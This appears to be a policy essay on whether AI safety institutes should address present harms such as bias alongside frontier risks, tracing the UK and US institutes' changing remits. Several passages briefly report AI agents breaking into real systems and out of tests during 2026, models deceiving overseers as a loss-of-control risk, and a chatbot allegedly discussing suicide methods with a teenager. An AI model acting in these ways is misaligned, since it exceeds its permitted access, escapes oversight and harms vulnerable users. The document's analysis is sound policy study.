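
The panel's members wanted to hear more about both current harms, particularly through social media, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, so the panel did not take one side of the summit dispute. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement of the importance of AI safety.

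Eleven people cannot measure public opinion. If the country were evenly split on a question, a random group of eleven would still divide 8 to 3 or more unevenly about 23% of the time. The setting may also have influenced them, since the panel's organiser, Connected by Data, had helped coordinate the open letter, and much of what the members heard came from the Fringe. Their discussions did show what people conclude after they have had time to learn and argue, which a poll cannot. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this case for deliberation at a later event, though she also saw a place for large surveys (Connected by Data, 2024).

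Complaints about exclusion have continued since the Bletchley summit. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent citizens' assembly and cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

### Harms that are existential for one person

US Vice President Kamala Harris gave the best-known official version of this case at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demanded global action. But she also described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner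 threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum" of risk, to individuals and communities as well as to humanity.

Her argument is a good reply to anyone who treats individual harms as minor. It does not settle how to divide a budget, because an engineered pandemic would be existential in the same sense for millions of people at once. Her examples also support covering present harms because such harms already happen. An expected-loss calculation therefore counts them in full, while it counts a catastrophe only in proportion to its probability, which nobody knows.

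Harris's examples were illustrations, but researchers had documented a similar case in American health care. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm ranked Black patients as less needy. They made up 17.7% of the patients it selected for extra help, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

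More recent allegations concern another kind of harm, from chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son over several months and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said it had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Unlike the hospital algorithm, which did not need a frontier model, ChatGPT ran on one of the most capable models of its time, so it is hard to separate frontier risk from present harm in this case.

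### What the AI ethics scholars argued

Some researchers go further than Harris and object to how people describe the catastrophic risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. It cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, replied with a statement.

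They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they linked the institute to visions of space colonies and trillions of digital people, and to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

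*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarizes their central claim that harm comes from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. It therefore calls for regulation that requires transparency, holds companies accountable and prevents the exploitation of workers. On this view, talk of a machine that escapes control understates the responsibility of the company that built it.

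The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, signed both the open letter and the Bletchley communique. It also published a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, which Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarises. Raji and Dobbe looked at real failures and argued that safety research should start from how systems go wrong in practice and whom they affect.

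The break-ins of 2026 greatly weaken the charge of hype, but they support the point about responsibility, because people set up the tests and were slow to notice what the agents were doing.

### Does frontier risk distract from present harms?

Many critics add that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms people already suffer. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and responds to it. Talk of catastrophe could divert public concern, funding or lawmaking from present harms, and the evidence differs for each.

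Public concern is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

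The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
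| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, a rise in concern, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The fall in perceived impact narrowly missed that standard and did not reappear in the larger repeat. In the repeat, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

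*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because rating scales let people report worry about everything at once, and reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

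Talking about present harms may build more public pressure over catastrophic risk than warning of extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

The limited evidence on funding does not suggest a collapse. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. In her London speech, Harris announced an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for work on issues such as discrimination and workers' rights. The 2023 grant and Harris's announcement came soon after extinction warnings reached the front pages, so there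 may still be a slower effect. Neither is evidence about public spending. A government that pays for a team of biological weapons testers might otherwise have spent the money on equality inspectors, or on something unrelated to AI.

A survey also cannot show what governments do. Voters can worry about two problems at once, but ministers have limited staff and parliamentary time, and they hear more from some lobbyists than from others. The agenda at Bletchley involved such a trade-off, with three of the four roundtables on risk covering frontier dangers and one covering democracy, human rights and fairness.

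Commercial interests and the race for investment look like larger obstacles to legislation and executive action on present harms than concern about catastrophe does. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the same week as the summit, required developers to give the government their safety test results. It also dealt with unsafe AI in hospitals and the labelling of synthetic content. The summits later retreated from frontier risk, but this did not help protect people from present harms, as it should have if concern about catastrophe had been the main obstacle. Still, we cannot know which laws governments would have passed if nobody had warned of extinction.

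### Lazar and Nelson's proposal to join the agendas

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argued that technical work alone cannot make AI safe and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. At a Stanford workshop that November, Lazar described this as combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

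Older technologies show that engineering skill is not enough, because a device can work as intended for the people its designers had in mind and still endanger others. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, point out that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around an average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates. During the Covid pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients.

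*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, so no amount of training or filtering can make a model safe by itself. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test and still do harm in a hospital where tired staff accept whatever it suggests.

The same approach applies to catastrophic risks. A company under pressure to release its model before a rival may cut testing short, whether the danger is bias or a cyberattack. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends senior safety staff, rewards for employees who point out problems, and honest reviews after near misses. Those measures would have helped the companies whose models broke into real systems in 2026.

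Valenzuela and Harding also report a mathematical argument for including people whom developers leave out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the argument from work with Simon Zhuang on AI systems that pursue a slightly wrong goal. If a system optimises only some of the independent things a person cares about, then under mild assumptions it will eventually sacrifice the rest, and the result can become arbitrarily bad for that person.

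Suppose a clinic's scheduling system divides 100 staff hours between seeing patients quickly and explaining their treatment, and is scored only on speed. Every hour it takes from explanations improves its score, so it eventually leaves no time for them. Hadfield-Menell assigned the different goals to different people. If only patients who need an interpreter depend on the longer explanations, a system that ignores those patients leaves them worse off than before.

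Safety researchers worry about powerful AI with badly specified goals for the same reason. Members of the workshop audience pointed out that the result depends on the goals being independent. It might not hold if faster appointments also helped the patients who needed interpreters. Still, the hospital algorithm failed in a related way when it optimized for cost, which is poor evidence of need, to the detriment of the people whose need that measure underrated.

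Developers can act on the argument. At the workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described an experiment in which roughly 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a language model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. Both performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias.

Lazar and Nelson's case is strongest as an argument about method. Someone who cares only about engineered pandemics could accept all of it and hire sociologists to study laboratory practice, but still leave the problem of biased hiring tools to others.

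### Whether one body can do all of this

The practical objection is that a small institute that tried to cover both kinds of harm might do neither job well, with only a few people on each problem and no authority over either. Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon takes biologists with security clearance. Proving that a company's hiring software discriminates takes lawyers, access to the company's hiring records, and usually the power to demand them. A very wide remit also makes it easier for ministers to drop an awkward subject without anyone noticing.

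An official American advisory committee recommended that the US institute treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader societal concerns, according to Data & Society's summary of its findings. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrarily separating bias or privacy from traditional safety topics. But the merits of a project include whether another body could do it better. The first demand in the Bletchley communique was real enforcement of existing law, which is a job for regulators and courts. Much of the critics' case therefore supports stronger regulators more than a broader institute.

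Assigning those harms to other regulators works only if the regulators have the money and powers to act, and are willing to act against the state itself. Police forces and welfare departments use some of the systems that the open letter condemned.

Some present harms belong with the institutes, because only their staff have the skills and access to study them. A team that already tests a company's newest chatbot for help with cyberattacks could also test how it responds, over weeks of conversation, to a teenager who talks about suicide. The civil society groups at the AI Fringe wanted Britain's institute to study products in use, because many risks appear only during use.

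## What the institutes were told to cover

Britain's institute originally had a remit for the kind of work those groups wanted. When Sunak announced it in October 2023, he promised that it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. A founding paper by the UK government set four priorities for early testing:

- whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or spread disinformation
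- how a model might harm society, for example through bias, discrimination, loss of privacy or psychological effects
- whether people could get round a model's safeguards
- whether a model had abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people overseeing it

Officials planned to run some of the tests of societal effects after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. But the institute would not regulate companies, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

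Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the government's definition of safety must be "an expansive one", reflecting the many harms that arise as AI becomes more capable and more embedded in society. The safety institute's founding remit largely did this, but it applied only to the most advanced models. A council's older fraud-detection software could treat people unfairly without coming to the safety institute's attention. A House of Lords committee (2024) still thought the government was focusing too narrowly on high-stakes AI safety.

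### The renaming of the UK institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

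In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

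The institute's earlier work only partly supports him. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on AI that reinforces social biases in transport or emergency services. In February 2024 it had also described a test in which language models gave teenagers with similar interests different career advice depending on their parents' wealth. This was a small part of its output, but the letter ruled out exactly this kind of work.

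Other research on society continued under the new name. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of political persuasion by researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 language models tried to change their minds on more than 700 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The most effective methods got models to pack their answers with factual claims but also tended to make those claims less accurate. The study is directly relevant to misinformation and democracy, which were among the societal effects in the founding paper.

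That month the institute also reported that a third of the British people it had surveyed had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. It did not abandon loss of control, though Meyer had suspected it might. Kyle warned in his letter that risks could come "from the models themselves", and the institute's directors warned the prime minister about this in November 2026.

When the institute was renamed, it gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and its 2025 research agenda listed criminal misuse as a research area. The new remit therefore includes some societal harms that are already happening, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but generally those that involve a crime. It covers a gang that clones a relative's voice to defraud a pensioner, but not an employer whose software unlawfully rejects disabled applicants, because that kind of discrimination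 is usually a civil matter.

Kyle was therefore right about most of the institute's work, but the government did narrow its mandate. The institute could previously have expanded its work on bias if the problem grew, but ministers have now told it not to study bias, so it would need their permission first.

### Reactions to the new remit

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no answer when the article appeared.

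The Ada Lovelace Institute has kept up this criticism. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a future AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). This question matters even to people who would leave bias to other bodies, because a minister defined the government institute's scope in 2025 by a letter and a statement, without a vote in Parliament, and a later minister could change it the same way.

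Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, focused instead on the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, at a time when AI companies were moving into military work. Frontier models have security weaknesses that may let adversaries extract sensitive data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the security institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial tests would lead to military systems being declared safe too early. She wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships. On this view, an institute too close to the companies and ministries that want to use the technology could fail even at security.

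Some people thought the institute was still too concerned with risk. Ayesha Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI. The summits were already moving in that direction.

### Who handles bias instead

Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, and pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. The challenge was a grant competition that awarded about £465,000 to four projects in 2024. AI assurance means methods and services for checking that AI systems work as they should. Both efforts may produce useful tools, but they can't make a company hand over records or stop using a biased system.

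Britain does have regulators with such powers, and they can do much more than AISI for a rejected job applicant. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate unlawful discrimination and take cases to court. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine organisations that misuse personal data up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that British regulators still cannot test AI systems before release or block a system that poses unacceptable risks. Existing law applies mainly when someone uses a system, so responsibility falls more on a hospital or employer than on the company that designed the software. People often cannot challenge a decision because they do not know AI was involved.

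In its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused". No single body coordinates the many regulators, and developers can pass liability on to customers who know less about the system. The committee heard about prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about other systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

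Even where oversight exists, ministers may not know whether it works. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reported the institute's finding that the government lacks ways to measure this in public services. Leaving bias to other bodies was reasonable in principle, since they have legal powers that AISI lacks. But the government narrowed AISI's remit without first filling the gaps in those bodies' remits.

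### The Trump administration and CAISI

The United States had already made a sharper change than Britain. The US AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was meant to test advanced models and help develop standards for identifying AI-generated content. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in January 2025.

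In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and dismissed AI safety as the title of a conference a couple of years earlier. He argued that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. He also said governments should ask whether safety rules proposed by a large company would benefit the public or the company. Critics of Bletchley had raised the same objection about regulatory capture.

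Vance still raised some societal concerns. He promised a "pro-worker" approach to AI and wanted American systems to be free of "ideological bias". By bias he meant political slant and censorship, while the human rights committee was concerned with unequal treatment of groups of people. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from an agreement with outside researchers and added language about reducing ideological bias.

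In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The department told it to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI would also compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The announcement did not mention loss of control, discrimination or privacy.

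In September 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for one kind of bias. It reported that they repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. So a technical institute can measure how slanted a model's answers are as well as how much the model helps with weapons, and choosing which slant to look for is a political decision.

The administration had dropped the language of safety, but by late 2026 it was treating early access to new models as a national security matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked leading American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. By then, CAISI had expanded its voluntary testing agreements to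 five major developers.

### The mandates compared

Governments have given the institutes different remits. The table summarises the official tasks of six bodies, based on their founding documents or the latest major change to their remits.

| Body | Frontier risk | Societal harms | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Some: fraud, child sexual abuse, persuasion; not bias | None |
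| US CAISI (2025) | Yes: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Few: foreign influence and censorship in rivals' models | None |
| EU AI Office (2024) | Yes: the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, including large-scale threats to fundamental rights | Can demand information, test and restrict models, and seek fines |
| Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | Some: dangerous uses and security | Yes: fairness, privacy, misinformation | None |
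| Singapore AI Safety Institute (2024) | Some: testing and safer model design | Yes: trustworthy content and wider effects of AI | None |
| India AI Safety Institute (2025) | Some: risk assessment and testing tools | Yes: bias, deepfakes, privacy | None |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the six with power to compel companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the risks from the most capable models include serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An institute can therefore have both a broad remit and strong powers, at least when legislation supports it.

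Even so, the practical work is narrower than the legal definition. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider other risks too, including those to fundamental rights, but the fixed list closely resembles AISI's. The Act covers both kinds of harm, but it leaves most supervision of hiring software and similar systems to national authorities, under rules that do not apply yet.

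The institutes in Japan, Singapore and India give societal harms more attention. Japan's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety, for example, lists fairness and privacy alongside security. But these institutes can only publish guidance, run tests and support research.

These differences made "safety" an awkward shared label. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government said the change reflected evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain took over as coordinator of the network, which has ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya.

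The new name describes a method, so members can still disagree about which harms to measure. When the network began in November 2024, governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including its use in fraud and sexual abuse. Members could continue that work under the new name, but the name doesn't commit them to it.

### How the International AI Safety Report drew its scope

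The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, involved the same choice about scope. Both full editions cover only general-purpose AI, so they exclude most predictive policing systems and the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. AISI hosts the report's secretariat, and the report does not recommend policies.

Within that limit, the first edition, published in January 2025, covered a broad range of risks. It sorted them into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks, which arise from the wide use of AI across society. Bias and loss of control had adjacent sections under malfunctions. The systemic risks included job losses, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, dependence on a few companies, and the gap between countries in AI research.

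The second edition, from February 2026, focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept sections on jobs, manipulation, and the use of AI-generated content in crime, and added one on human autonomy, which covered AI companions and whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the research gap no longer had sections of their own. Bengio's team said the narrower scope was meant to complement broader work, such as that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

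The second edition dropped much of what the signatories of the 2023 open letter cared about, but besides catastrophic risks it kept, like AISI, the societal harms that grow as models become more capable. That is a workable rule for a technical body, although it leaves out harms that need no technical advance, such as those caused by a cheap, biased system that a welfare department applies to a million people.

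### The committee report and whether one body should do both jobs

MPs have since recommended action on both kinds of harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI's research but noted that the work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. For example, the government has no legal right of access to new models and cannot halt a dangerous release, and companies have no duty to report incidents. People harmed by AI also lack adequate means of redress.

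The committee concluded that no single approach would be enough. It suggested that Britain might need five together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a digital rights framework that gives people protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Several of the missing powers would help with both frontier risk and societal harms. A duty to report incidents could cover both an agent that breaks out of a test and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. Access to a model would let testers check whether it helps users with weapons and whether it gives discriminatory answers. This is a good reason to write the powers into law together.

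It is a weaker reason to give both jobs to AISI, since discrimination cases also need lawyers and access to employers' records. A company might be less willing to show AISI an unreleased model if AISI could use what it learned in a discrimination case, though a legal right of access would reduce this problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. They would like AISI to help build up Britain's AI testing industry, but even that would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

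The human rights committee prefers one independent oversight body with powers to investigate and punish. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's proposed bill would regulate AI in decisions about individuals and ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control. One regulator would then cover both kinds of harm. AISI could do some of the testing for this regulator and for the equality and data protection regulators, and the regulators would decide whether a company had broken the law.

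MPs also insisted that decisions about which risks society should accept belong to a government accountable to Parliament. Ministers have yet to settle on an approach. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety* that by mid-October, more than two years after promising legislation on the most powerful models, the government had not introduced any. It had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.
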